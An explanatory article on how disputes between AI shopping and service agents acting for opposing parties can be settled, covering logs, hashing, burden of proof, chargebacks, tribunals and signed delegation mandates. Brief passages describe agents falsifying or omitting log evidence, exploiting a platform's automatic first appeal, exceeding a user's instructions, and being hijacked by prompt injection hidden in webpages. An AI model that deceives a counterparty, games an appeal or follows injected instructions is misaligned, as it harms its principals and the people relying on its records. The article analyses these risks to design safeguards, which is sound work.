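# Resolving factual disputes between AI agents acting for opposing parties

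## What do two agents disagree about when they dispute a fact?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as searching, sending emails, negotiating, placing orders and paying. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, who bears the legal consequences. The other side of a deal is the counterparty, which may have its own agent. Two principals have a factual dispute when their agents give different accounts of what happened. In a dispute over meaning, both sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether it satisfies the words of their agreement. Real cases often mix the two, and much of the work in settling them is separating the questions of fact from the questions of meaning.

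The subject has become practical because consumers now have agents that can spend their money. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In the United States, subscribers can approve these purchases through a payment tool called ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The tool requires a security check for every purchase and keeps existing card protections for eligible disputes (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*). Meta's rival assistant, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the US and Canada within six weeks of its launch, and they used it most often for shopping, according to Meta figures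 cited in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026).

Some of these agents already start exchanges that can end in a dispute. For example, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises a Dot that notices that a television the user recently bought now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, requests a refund. If the shop also has an agent, the two may have different records of the price, the date or the policy.

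### Two accurate logs

In a hypothetical case, a buyer's agent pays a seller's agent $600 for a month of machine translation, covering 100,000 calls. In each call, the seller's server receives text and returns a translation. The seller owes a full refund if it answers fewer than 95% of the calls within 200 milliseconds. At the end of the month, the seller's log has 96.2% of calls on time, so by that log the seller would owe nothing. The buyer's log has 92.8%, so by that log the seller would owe the full $600.

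The two logs can differ without anyone having falsified them, because the parties measured different intervals. The seller timed each call at its server, from receiving the request to sending the reply. The buyer timed each call from sending the request to receiving the reply, so its figure also includes network time in both directions. If a call takes 180 milliseconds at the server and 35 on the network, the seller records 180 milliseconds, which is on time, while the buyer records 215, which is late.

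A call's total time is *s* + *n*, where *s* is the time at the server and *n* is everything else. The seller counts a call as punctual if *s* ≤ 200 milliseconds, and the buyer does so if *s* + *n* ≤ 200. Since *n* cannot be negative, an accurate buyer's log can never contain more punctual calls than an accurate seller's log of the same calls. The seller's figure of 96.2% is higher than the buyer's 92.8%, so both logs could be accurate. It is easy to check whether the difference in measurement explains the gap, because exactly 3,400 calls would have to have taken at most 200 milliseconds at the server but more than 200 on receipt.

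*Some latency measurement pitfalls* gives examples, picked to show the range, of delays measured at both the client and the server for the same systems, and some of the differences are large. Part of the delay can arise on the client's own machine, where requests queue in the networking software or the operating system while the service itself runs smoothly. The seller's measurements therefore leave out delays that the buyer experiences, but the buyer may be causing some of those delays.

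A contract can remove the difficulty by choosing one clock, and commercial contracts tend to choose the seller's. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation and AutoML Translation Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, which sets out the reliability Google promises, defines downtime as a period of at least one full minute in which more than 5% of valid requests return an internal error, measured at the server. Slow replies do not count. A service that failed 4% of requests in every minute of the month would still score 100% uptime. The customer must claim within 30 days, and Google decides any dispute in good faith from its own logs and other available information. Conflicting logs cannot cause a deadlock under such terms, because one party owns the clock, keeps the log that counts and makes the decision.

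### Four questions inside one claim

Suppose the buyer now demands the $600. The adjudicator (the human, AI system, panel or vote that decides the dispute) faces four questions: whose agent acted, whether its principal had authorised it, what happened, and whether what happened counts under the agreement. Strong evidence on one question may not help answer the other three.

**Whose agent acted?** The usual evidence is a *digital signature*. The agent or its principal holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a code from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the message. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It does not show who had the key at the time or whether the message is true, since a seller's agent can also sign a false log. Identity can also be in dispute because an agent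 never identified itself. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court set aside a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its customers' accounts. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes that dispute as centred on the developer's choice not to identify the software to the website as an active AI agent. How the law attributes an agent's acts to a principal is a separate question.

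**Had the principal authorised it?** A mandate, a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to do, helps to answer this question. Without one, the payment trail is weak evidence, because a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). But a mandate does not show that the agent used good judgement. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It buys non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend, picks a hotel far from the beach, and agrees to revised terms from the airline's agent without noticing that they no longer include checked bags. Every payment is within the authorisation and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, so the family's complaint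 is about their own agent's judgement. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues make the same point about payment protocols that rely on signed mandates. The signatures are strong evidence for the facts they cover, but they do not show that the signed shopping cart matched the request. In the translation case, a mandate for "one month of translation, up to $600" would settle that the purchase was authorised, but it would not be evidence about the 3,400 late calls.

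When agents disagree about **what happened**, the answer depends on records, and cryptographic hashing is one of several techniques that make records harder to falsify. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single digit gives an unrelated one, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the seller's agent sends the buyer's agent a hash of its log every night, the buyer's agent can detect whether the seller later substitutes a more favorable log for those days, because the new log won't match the hashes.

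A *hash chain* applies the same idea entry by entry. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so the fingerprint of entry *k* is *h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ), where *e*ₖ is the content of the entry and H is the hash function. An edit to call 40,000 changes every fingerprint from there to the end. This protects the record only if someone other than the seller holds a later fingerprint, because a seller who has shown the chain to nobody can edit an entry and quickly recompute the rest.

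A *timestamp* attaches a time to a record. A timestamp from the agent's own clock is only as trustworthy as whoever controls that clock. If an outside service signs the record's hash together with the time, the timestamp shows that the record existed by then. These measures protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries. A log with integrity can still contain a wrong duration, or be incomplete because the agent never recorded some calls.

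**Does it count?** The agreement in the example says "within 200 milliseconds" but doesn't specify which clock to use. Both principals could accept both logs as accurate and still disagree about the refund. Definitions can matter this much in real contracts too. *Formal Verification of Service Level Agreements Through Distributed Monitoring* (Nobakht, de Gouw and de Boer, 2015) reports that Hogben and Pannetrat applied two real service contracts to the same history of a system. Because the contracts used different periods of time, one provider would have reported 0% availability and the other 100%.

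If both logs are accurate, the translation case is a dispute over meaning, though it looks like a factual one. Settling the meaning can bring the factual dispute back. If the adjudicator rules that the time of receipt counts, the seller has good reason to question the buyer's log, which is the only one that records that time.

### Who holds the money, and who loses a tie

Evidence matters because somebody acts on it, here by paying the seller or refunding the buyer. *Escrow* means that a third party holds the $600 until a condition is met or someone decides the dispute, so the winner doesn't have to collect from the loser. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain (a ledger of which many computers keep matching copies) that can hold money and release it according to its code. In the example, the code would compare one number with 95. It would pay the seller if given 96.2 and refund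 the buyer if given 92.8. The program can't time the calls itself, so it depends on an *oracle*, a mechanism that supplies facts about the outside world.

*Arbitration* is a private procedure in which the parties agree, usually in advance, to accept the decision of someone other than a court. Courts generally enforce that decision. Any adjudicator needs two rules for cases with poor evidence. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The *standard of proof* is how probable a fact must be before the adjudicator treats it as established. In ordinary civil cases in English and American courts, the fact need only be more likely than not.

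These rules can determine who gets the whole $600, even when the facts are the same. Suppose an adjudicator reads both logs and thinks it exactly as likely as not that the service fell short. The seller keeps the money if the buyer has to prove the shortfall, but the buyer gets it back if the seller has to prove that it performed. If the buyer has the burden and the agreement sets a stricter standard, say 75%, an adjudicator who is 65% sure of the shortfall must refuse the refund despite believing that the buyer is probably right.

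### Error, measurement, gap or lie

The agents may have arrived at 96.2% and 92.8% because they used different clocks. The difference could also come from a mistake, missing records or a deliberate lie, and each cause calls for a different response. Comparing the two logs call by call usually narrows the possibilities.

If the match turns up 3,400 calls that were on time at the server but late on receipt, by amounts plausible for network traffic, the cause is a *difference in measurement*, and investigating anyone's honesty would waste time. The parties need a ruling on which clock counts and, for the next month, a clause that names it. It would also help them to agree on a margin, since no two clocks match perfectly and a result of 94.9% would depend on 100 calls out of 100,000.

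An *honest error* is a wrong report that nobody intended. For instance, the buyer's agent might have counted every retried call as an additional late one. Even the best agents commonly make errors of this general sort. Koc and colleagues gave 19 models 100 everyday tasks in workspaces full of outdated and conflicting files, and the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. The grading is strict, since one missed requirement fails the whole attempt, but some of the failures cost money. In an earlier round of the same tests, 40.3% of attempts on bill payments recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, according to the Taiwanese news report *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成* (林, 2026).

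The remedy for an honest error is for both sides to recompute the result from the raw entries, applying the same rule to the same data. Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute, because a successful rerun is weak evidence that the original run succeeded. Koc (2026) reports in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks, but on all three attempts on only 48.8%. The same model therefore both passed and failed on about a quarter of the tasks, though some of that variation may come from the grading.

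A *missing record* is harder to fix because missing information can't be recomputed. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe an agent that tries to book a resort within a fixed budget from a page that gives a nightly rate but does not mention tax. If the final bill exceeds the budget, the only record of what the page displayed when the agent decided is the agent's own. Their survey suggests that such gaps are widespread. Of 330 online merchants, only 18 published enough for an automated visitor to determine the full price.

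Agents also leave out evidence. In one task from Koc and colleagues, an agent had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files behind the choice. The agent picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but 518 attempts failed solely because it did not name the required files. An agent that does this leaves its principal with little evidence to show a sceptical counterparty, even when the decision is good.

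The parties can at least calculate how much a gap in a log matters. Suppose the seller's log lacks 3,000 of the 100,000 calls, and 96.2% of the remaining 97,000, or 93,314, were on time. The true share is 93.3% if all the missing calls were late and 96.3% if they were all on time. The refund threshold lies between the two, so the log cannot settle whether a refund is due, and the outcome will depend on which party has the burden of proof. An independent record, written by someone the party relying on it does not control, would have helped, but the parties have to arrange for one before the calls take place.

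The remaining source of dispute is lying. The seller's agent might change 240 milliseconds to 190 in a few thousand entries, or leave out the late calls. Researchers have begun to run experiments on selective omission by agents with private records. Better arithmetic does not prevent lying, and ordering the seller to pay what it already owed hardly deters it. A seller that admits the shortfall loses $600. If it lies, and the buyer can expose the lie with probability *p*, it expects to lose *p* × (600 + *F*), where *F* is a penalty on top of the refund. Lying pays unless *F* is at least 600 × (1 − *p*)/*p*. If the chance of exposure is one in four, the penalty must be at least $1,800, three times the price of the service. One way to secure the penalty is a bond, money that a party puts up with its claim and loses if the adjudicator rejects the claim. But an entry altered on purpose and an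 entry corrupted by a bug can look identical in the log, so a bond large enough to deter liars will sometimes penalize a principal whose agent made a mistake.

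## How are factual disputes over online purchases settled today?

Most disputes over online purchases involve too little money to justify suing or hiring an arbitrator. *Online dispute resolution* is the general name for procedures that handle such disputes over the internet, from the first complaint to the decision. Marketplaces run some of these procedures, banks and card companies run others, and a few governments have set up online tribunals. They all predate AI shopping agents, but a principal whose agent buys the wrong thing today will probably end up using one of them.

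These procedures don't always establish what happened. Many cases end because one side gives up, misses a deadline or accepts a compromise. In the rest, the outcome depends a lot on who holds the records and the money.

### eBay and PayPal

eBay began experimenting with dispute resolution in 1999, when Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, launched a pilot for its buyers and sellers. The pilot grew into a company, SquareTrade, whose mediators resolved several million disputes over the ratings that eBay users give each other. But SquareTrade could not address many other kinds of dispute from outside eBay's network. eBay therefore took the work in-house in 2003 and hired Colin Rule, its first full-time employee devoted to disputes, as Rule recounts in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017).

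Only about 1% of purchases on eBay led to a problem, but that came to more than 60 million disputes a year. A thousand mediators would each have had to close 60,000 cases a year, or about 240 every working day. Rule's team wrote software to help the parties settle and left the exceptions to people.

Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, describe the steps that a buyer went through at the time:

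1. The buyer opens a case within 30 days of the actual or expected delivery date and answers a series of questions. The case has to fit one of two claims: the item never arrived, or it did not match the listing. The buyer also proposes a solution.
2. The buyer and seller negotiate through eBay's messaging system. If they get nowhere, the buyer can escalate the case three business days after first contacting the seller.
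3. A team at eBay reviews the case and tells the buyer within 48 hours whether it qualifies for a refund of the price and the original shipping cost.

The questions at the start make the later steps much easier. A complaint like "this seller cheated me" is hard to check. If the buyer instead claims that a package has not arrived, eBay can compare the claim with the carrier's tracking record, which neither the buyer nor the seller writes. eBay could also prevent some disputes by telling a buyer who started to worry on the fourth day that packages from that seller's location took seven days on average.

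Negotiation alone would have left many of the hardest cases unresolved. A seller who has sent a broken laptop already has the buyer's money and gains nothing by agreeing to a refund. Rule's team therefore let either side move a case to the next stage without the other's consent. eBay also owned the payment service PayPal at the time, so a refund did not depend on the seller's cooperation.

eBay's records were best for events on its own platform, such as the wording of the listing, the messages and the payment. They could not show whether a vase was already cracked when the seller packed it.

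Software alone is often said to settle 90% of eBay's disputes, but much of that volume comes from very simple cases in which someone wins an auction and then doesn't pay. According to Del Duca and colleagues, the software handled tens of millions of these cases a year. The seller reports the unpaid bid, and the buyer can pay, prove that they already paid, or ask to cancel. If the buyer does not respond, or the seller is not satisfied, the seller can put a strike on the buyer's account. Too many strikes in a short time lead to a suspension.

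Buyers can appeal a strike, and the software grants every first appeal, whatever the buyer writes. Since 98% of appeals are first appeals, staff review only a few thousand a year by Rule's count (the 2014 article puts human interventions in the tens of thousands).

eBay could afford to be this generous because so little was at stake. The seller had not shipped anything and had lost only eBay's fee on the sale, usually less than 1–2% of the price. One strike did little harm to a buyer, and neither did one undeserved pardon to anyone else. The arrangement also relied on buyers not knowing that their first appeal would succeed. An AI agent may well have read Rule's article, and a $600 refund would give it a much better reason to use the free appeal.

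Software settles a much smaller share of disputes when someone has to weigh evidence. Tsurel, Doron and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked at eBay, write that simple cases can be automated but that people resolve most disputes, because fixed rules can't deal adequately with intricate ones. They built a large dataset of eBay disputes as a first step towards software that would assist the human staff. Their account is probably compatible with the 90% figure, which presumably includes unpaid bids and cases that the buyer and seller settled themselves.

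eBay also kept its task manageable by refusing hard cases. Its basic guarantee excluded services, so it would have turned away the translation dispute. The guarantee also covered only the purchase price and shipping. Del Duca and colleagues give the example of a phone whose faulty battery sets fire to the buyer's home: the buyer can recover the price of the phone through eBay but has to go elsewhere for the fire damage. For vehicles and business equipment, where more money is at stake, eBay set up separate procedures with their own limits.

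Users rarely saw eBay as an impartial mediator, since it also sets the fees, promotes some listings over others and suspends accounts. Rule had at first thought it could be credible because it was neither the buyer nor the seller. eBay's practical advantage was that it charged no filing fee. An independent mediator has to charge someone, and few people will pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute. eBay found that the extra business from reassured customers more than covered the cost of mediation.

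### Card chargebacks

A buyer who paid by card can also ask the bank that issued the card, called the *issuer*, to reverse the payment. This reversal is called a *chargeback*, and it is available at any shop that accepts the card, even one without its own dispute procedure. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, writes the rules that the issuer and the merchant's bank must follow.

The cardholder reports the problem to the issuer. Cardholders usually have around 120 days to do this, depending on the network and the type of complaint. The issuer then assigns a *reason code*, a number that classifies the complaint. For example, Visa's code 10.4 is for fraud in purchases made without the physical card, and 13.3 is for goods or services that were defective or not as described. The code determines which evidence is relevant. Proof of delivery to the cardholder's home can help rebut a claim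 of fraud, but not a claim that the goods were defective.

In a chargeback, the merchant loses the disputed amount before anyone has examined its side. If the card issuer opens an *inquiry* instead, it asks questions first and the merchant keeps the money during the investigation, according to *Responding to chargebacks and inquiries* by Shopify, which makes software for running online shops. In either case the merchant must respond by a deadline, typically within a few weeks at most. Shopify automatically collects and submits some evidence, and the merchant can add its own.

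The issuer then decides, although the cardholder is its customer and the merchant is not. Since March 2026, merchants that use Shopify's payment service have been able to read some of the reasoning, in memos that explain why the issuer opened a chargeback or decided it in the cardholder's favour (Shopify, *Issuer memos now available for disputes*, 2026). If the issuer and the merchant's bank still disagree, the card network can arbitrate, but the fees can reach hundreds of dollars, which rules out arbitration for most consumer purchases.

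If the evidence is thin, the merchant generally loses. A cardholder can often start a chargeback with little more than a statement, while the merchant needs documents to get its money back. Contesting a small order may not be worth the effort. If a response takes $25 of staff time and has a 30% chance of success, contesting a $40 order recovers $12 on average, so the merchant does better to let the money go, even if it delivered what it promised. Contesting a $600 order recovers $180 on average, which is worth the effort. A merchant's record of lost chargebacks is therefore poor evidence of how often it failed its customers. Even so, Shopify warns that a high chargeback rate can affect a shop's payment account and its access to some features.

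Some of the evidence in this system is indirect. Under a Visa rule called Compelling Evidence 3.0, a merchant can rebut a fraud claim by pointing to earlier, undisputed purchases with the same card that match the disputed one on details such as the device or internet address. These purchases don't directly show who made the disputed one, but they make it more likely that the cardholder did, and Visa treats that as enough.

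In the translation case, the buyer would claim that the service was not as described and send the log with 92.8% of calls on time. The seller would send the log with 96.2%. The issuer's records prove that the buyer paid $600, which nobody disputes, but contain nothing about the speed of any call. A bank employee would have to choose between two logs without being able to check either.

Reliable counts of chargebacks are harder to find than eBay's figures. *Chargebacks in agentic commerce*, an article from the payment company Checkout.com, cites a forecast that the number of chargebacks worldwide will grow by 24% between 2025 and 2028. The figure deserves some caution because companies that help merchants with disputes have an interest in such forecasts.

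### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal in the Canadian province of British Columbia, opened to the public in 2016. It hears small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, among other matters, and handles thousands of cases a year. An online questionnaire helps people work out their legal options and file a claim. The parties can then negotiate, and if they can't agree, a staff member tries to broker a settlement. The remaining cases go to an independent tribunal member, who usually decides them on written evidence. The winner can file the order with a court to give it the same force as the court's own orders.

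The Civil Resolution Tribunal doesn't hold the parties' money or keep records of their dealings, so it relies on what they submit. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it considered whether an airline was liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's webpage on bereavement travel ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but did not get the reduction.

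The case became famous because the tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. How the tribunal established the facts has received less attention. Moffatt had to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, and the proof had several parts:

- Moffatt submitted a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative had already admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The decision does not mention any log of the conversation from the airline.
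- Air Canada argued that its contract terms protected it but did not submit the relevant terms. The tribunal held that it had not proved this defence.
- Moffatt reported that an employee had said on the phone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way. Air Canada offered no other figure, although it was in the best position to know the fare. The tribunal drew an *adverse inference*, meaning that it assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the party that failed to provide it.

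The tribunal thus never had to choose between two conflicting records. If Air Canada had produced a log showing a different answer, the tribunal would have had to weigh it against Moffatt's screenshot, and each party could have edited its own record. That dispute would have been much closer to the translation case, and *Moffatt* offers little guidance on how to decide it. The adverse inference would be more useful in the translation case. If the seller refused to produce its raw log, an adjudicator could reasonably assume that the log would show more late calls.

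The tribunal also made mistakes with numbers that nobody disputed. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, but the tribunal added these up to $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36. It then used the wrong total to "correct" a subtraction that Moffatt had done properly. It also overstated the reduced fare for the outbound flight by $10, giving the sum of $380, $62.12 and $22.11 as $474.23 instead of $464.23. The damages should have been $670.88, but the tribunal awarded $650.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The $20 difference hardly matters, but a program that recomputed the sums would have caught both errors.

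The tribunal issued its decision 15 months after Moffatt bought the tickets, with nine pages of reasons that the losing side could challenge in court. eBay promised a result within 48 hours of escalation, but its employees did not have to write reasons like these.

### The EU platform that closed

In 2016, the European Union opened an online platform where consumers could file complaints against online traders. The platform sent the trader a request to use an approved dispute body and passed the case on if the trader agreed. If the trader did not agree, the platform could do nothing more, because it had neither eBay's control over payments nor a tribunal's legal power.

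The law required online traders to link to the platform, which attracted two to three million visitors a year. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which abolished the platform, only a minority of visitors filed a complaint, and traders responded positively to only 2% of complaints, so about 200 cases a year reached a dispute body. These figures imply roughly 10,000 complaints a year, or one for every 200 to 300 visitors. In a 2022 public consultation, only 5% of consumers who responded had used the platform, and most respondents thought the EU should substantially improve or close it. The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July 2025.

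The number of visitors probably exaggerated the demand, since the compulsory links would have brought in many people who had no dispute. The 2% figure is more informative because it counts only cases in which a consumer had complained. The trader usually had the consumer's money already and could keep it by ignoring the message. By contrast, an eBay seller who ignored a complaint risked losing the case and having to refund the buyer, and a merchant who ignores a chargeback has already lost the money.

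British Columbia's tribunal doesn't hold money or records either, but it works because it can make binding orders against parties that don't want to take part. A forum therefore needs legal power over the parties or control over the money. A dispute service for AI agents that has neither, and asks for the other side's consent only after something has gone wrong, will probably get results like the EU's. Consent is much easier to get before the deal, when neither principal knows which of them will later want to avoid a decision.

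### When an agent made the purchase

Merchants now receive orders from AI agents whether or not they have prepared for them. On 28 September 2026, Shopify began letting agents in shoppers' browsers complete the checkout in its online shops. These agents can change the delivery address, apply a discount code and place the order once the shopper agrees. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that merchants did not have to turn the feature on and that Shopify's documentation does not describe a way to turn it off.

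The existing chargeback codes still apply when an agent's purchase goes wrong. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, lists the main codes for these disputes in *User Consent in Agentic Payments*. They include fraud, cancelled subscriptions and goods that were not as described. None of them fits well when a shopper asked an agent to shop and received exactly what it ordered, but never wanted that item. The shopper can claim that the purchase was unauthorised, which is debatable, or that the goods did not match their description, which is false.

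Agents also make some of the usual evidence less useful. An agent that runs in a data centre does not have the shopper's internet address, so its purchases may not match the shopper's earlier ones. *Chargebacks in agentic commerce* advises merchants to move beyond signals like internet addresses and collect verifiable evidence that the shopper delegated the purchase. Visa relaxed its matching rule somewhat on 24 October 2026, when it began counting earlier purchases at more than one merchant. Chargeflow says this helps with agent orders from shoppers who have little history at a particular store. Chargeflow also advises merchants not to treat setting up an agent as blanket approval, but to prove consent for each disputed order with evidence of what the shopper delegated, which cart they approved and which agent placed the order.

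On 25 November 2026, Shopify announced that it was giving merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on orders placed by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Evidence from the checkout is most useful if the shopper saw and approved the final order, because the merchant can then answer a claim that the purchase was unauthorised. It is less useful if the shopper's complaint is about the agent. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a refundable hotel room, and the agent books a non-refundable one while the shopper is asleep. The checkout can record which room the agent booked, but not what the shopper asked for, unless the agent passes the request on.

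The bank has the same problem, since it may see only the payment. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that six banks called in September 2026 for an auditable record that runs from the customer's instruction to the outcome of the payment. A signed mandate could supply part of that record.

US law gives banks a strong reason to want a record of what a customer told an AI agent to buy. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and other electronic payments from personal accounts. A customer who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50, and if a dispute over liability goes to court, the bank has to prove that the payment was authorised. Credit card law has a similar limit and puts the same burden on the issuer. A bank that doesn't know what the customer's instruction was would find it hard to prove that the agent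 followed it.

It is unclear whether the bank would have to prove that much. Under the official commentary on the debit rules, a customer who gives a relative a debit card is liable even if the relative spends more than they agreed, until the customer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a customer who gave an agent access to an account would be liable when the agent overspent, and the bank would need to prove only that the customer had granted access.

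But the commentary is about people, and it could be applied to software in several ways. One could treat the agent as the customer's tool, so that the customer made the payment, or treat the company behind the agent as the one that exceeded its permission. A third party might also have taken control of the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a webpage it read. That payment looks more like theft, though the customer did give the agent access. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for agents' mistakes as murky, which seems fair.

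The type of card also matters, a panel at a banking conference noted in November 2026, according to PYMNTS. US credit card law lets customers dispute a charge for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, even if they authorised the payment. The debit law deals with errors in the payment itself, so debit customers with a complaint about the goods depend more on the card network's rules. Neither law helps much if a customer's agent agreed to buy the wrong thing and the merchant delivered it as agreed. A company that bought the translation service could not use the debit protections, because they do not cover business accounts.

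Some banks have set their own rules before the law is clear. Wells Fargo told its customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). But a bank's terms can't remove rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act grants, so the notice does not settle which of an agent's payments are unauthorised. JPMorgan Chase avoids the question by blocking purchases that agents make with card details their customers gave them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). This prevents some disputes, but it also blocks purchases that customers wanted.

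At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider can improve the agent, which neither the bank nor the merchant can do, and it can spread the cost over many users. But users would have less reason to give careful instructions, and some would later claim that they had asked for something else.

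The provider often has the only record of what the user asked for, so the choice of who pays for mistakes also affects the evidence. A provider that never pays has little reason to keep that record or hand it over. If it always pays, it will keep careful records, but it will also want them to show that the agent followed the user's instructions.

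## How can anyone prove whose agent acted and what it was allowed to do?

Suppose the buyer in the translation case instead demands the $600 back on the grounds that it never authorised the purchase. The seller then has to show that the agent was acting for the buyer and that the buyer had allowed it to buy this service at this price. Engineers have designed several kinds of signed record for this purpose. These records work well when the buyer approved something specific, but help much less when the buyer gave a loose instruction and the agent decided the details.

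### Linking an agent to a person or company

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three tools for attributing actions to agents and their users. All three can apply to an *agent instance*, meaning an agent as it runs for one user, with its own history and tools. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so evidence about the model does not show which customer placed an order.

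*Identity binding* means checking the identity of a person or organisation and linking it to an agent or its actions. It would let the seller prove that the order came from an agent tied to the buyer's company, but not that the company wanted the order, since an attacker might have hijacked the agent. It is still probably the tool the seller needs most, because a court can order a company, but not an agent, to pay.

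*Certification* means that someone vouches for a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how it handles sensitive information or how much autonomy its user has given it. The counterparty must be able to check that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with, and the certifier must be able to revoke it. A certificate lets the counterparty prove that the certifier made the claim, but the claim is only as reliable as the certifier. Chan and colleagues cite the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without making the checks it advertised. A 2009 study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

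An *agent ID* uniquely identifies an agent instance and can come with other information, such as certificates. It would let the seller prove that the agent that negotiated on Monday was the one that paid on Wednesday, or trace a helper agent back to the agent that created it. The ID needs cryptographic protection so that other agents can't copy it, and it is useful only if counterparties recognise it. It does not have to name the user.

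### Passing on a limited permission

Even when we know whose agent acted, we may not know what it was allowed to do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose using one chain of credentials to prove both. They build on two existing standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to their account at another, such as letting a calendar read their flight bookings. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is.

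In their design, the user signs in with an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. The agent can then present three *tokens*, which are small digital records that other software can verify:

- The user's ID token identifies the person. The identity provider signs it.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token gives the agent permission to act. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes. It can also set limits and an expiry time.

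If the buyer's agent presents these tokens, the seller's software first checks the identity provider's signature and the agent's token. It then checks the user's signature on the delegation token and recomputes the two hashes, which shows whether the permission belongs to this user and this agent. The agent should also have to prove it holds its private key, because a thief can copy a token. Finally, the software compares the purchase with the limits in the permission and checks that the permission is still in force.

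Checking that a permission is still valid takes more than reading its expiry time, because the user may have revoked it early. A seller that checks only the expiry time might accept a one-hour permission 55 minutes after the user withdrew it. The delegation token can include an address where the seller can ask whether the user has revoked it. The seller should also save the answer and the time it was received in case of a later dispute, since a permission that is invalid today may have been valid on the day of the purchase.

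Agents can complicate the chain of authorisation by passing part of a task to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic methods that stop each further delegation from widening the permission. An agent with a $600 limit could give a helper a limit of $200, but not $800. In VERA, one of the systems surveyed, a helper shared by two agents keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid, so a buyer who revokes a permission does not necessarily stop the helper.

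### What the Agent Payments Protocol records

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies these ideas to shopping. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in, now hosts the work to standardise it. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. They therefore treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker. Users give approval on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software without a language model.

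Many descriptions of AP2 use the names from its first version. *Agents of Commerce*, for example, describes an intent mandate with the user's rules for a purchase, such as price limits and timing, and a cart mandate for the seller's side of the deal. A third mandate authorised the payment. Version 0.2 has two types, the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate, and each can be open or closed, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase, roughly as the intent mandate did. A closed mandate covers one exact purchase, so a closed Checkout Mandate roughly replaces the cart mandate.

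If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent puts together a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout record of what it is offering.
2. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface creates a signed Checkout Mandate and a signed Payment Mandate, both closed. A hash of the merchant's checkout record links the two.
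4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the payment token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

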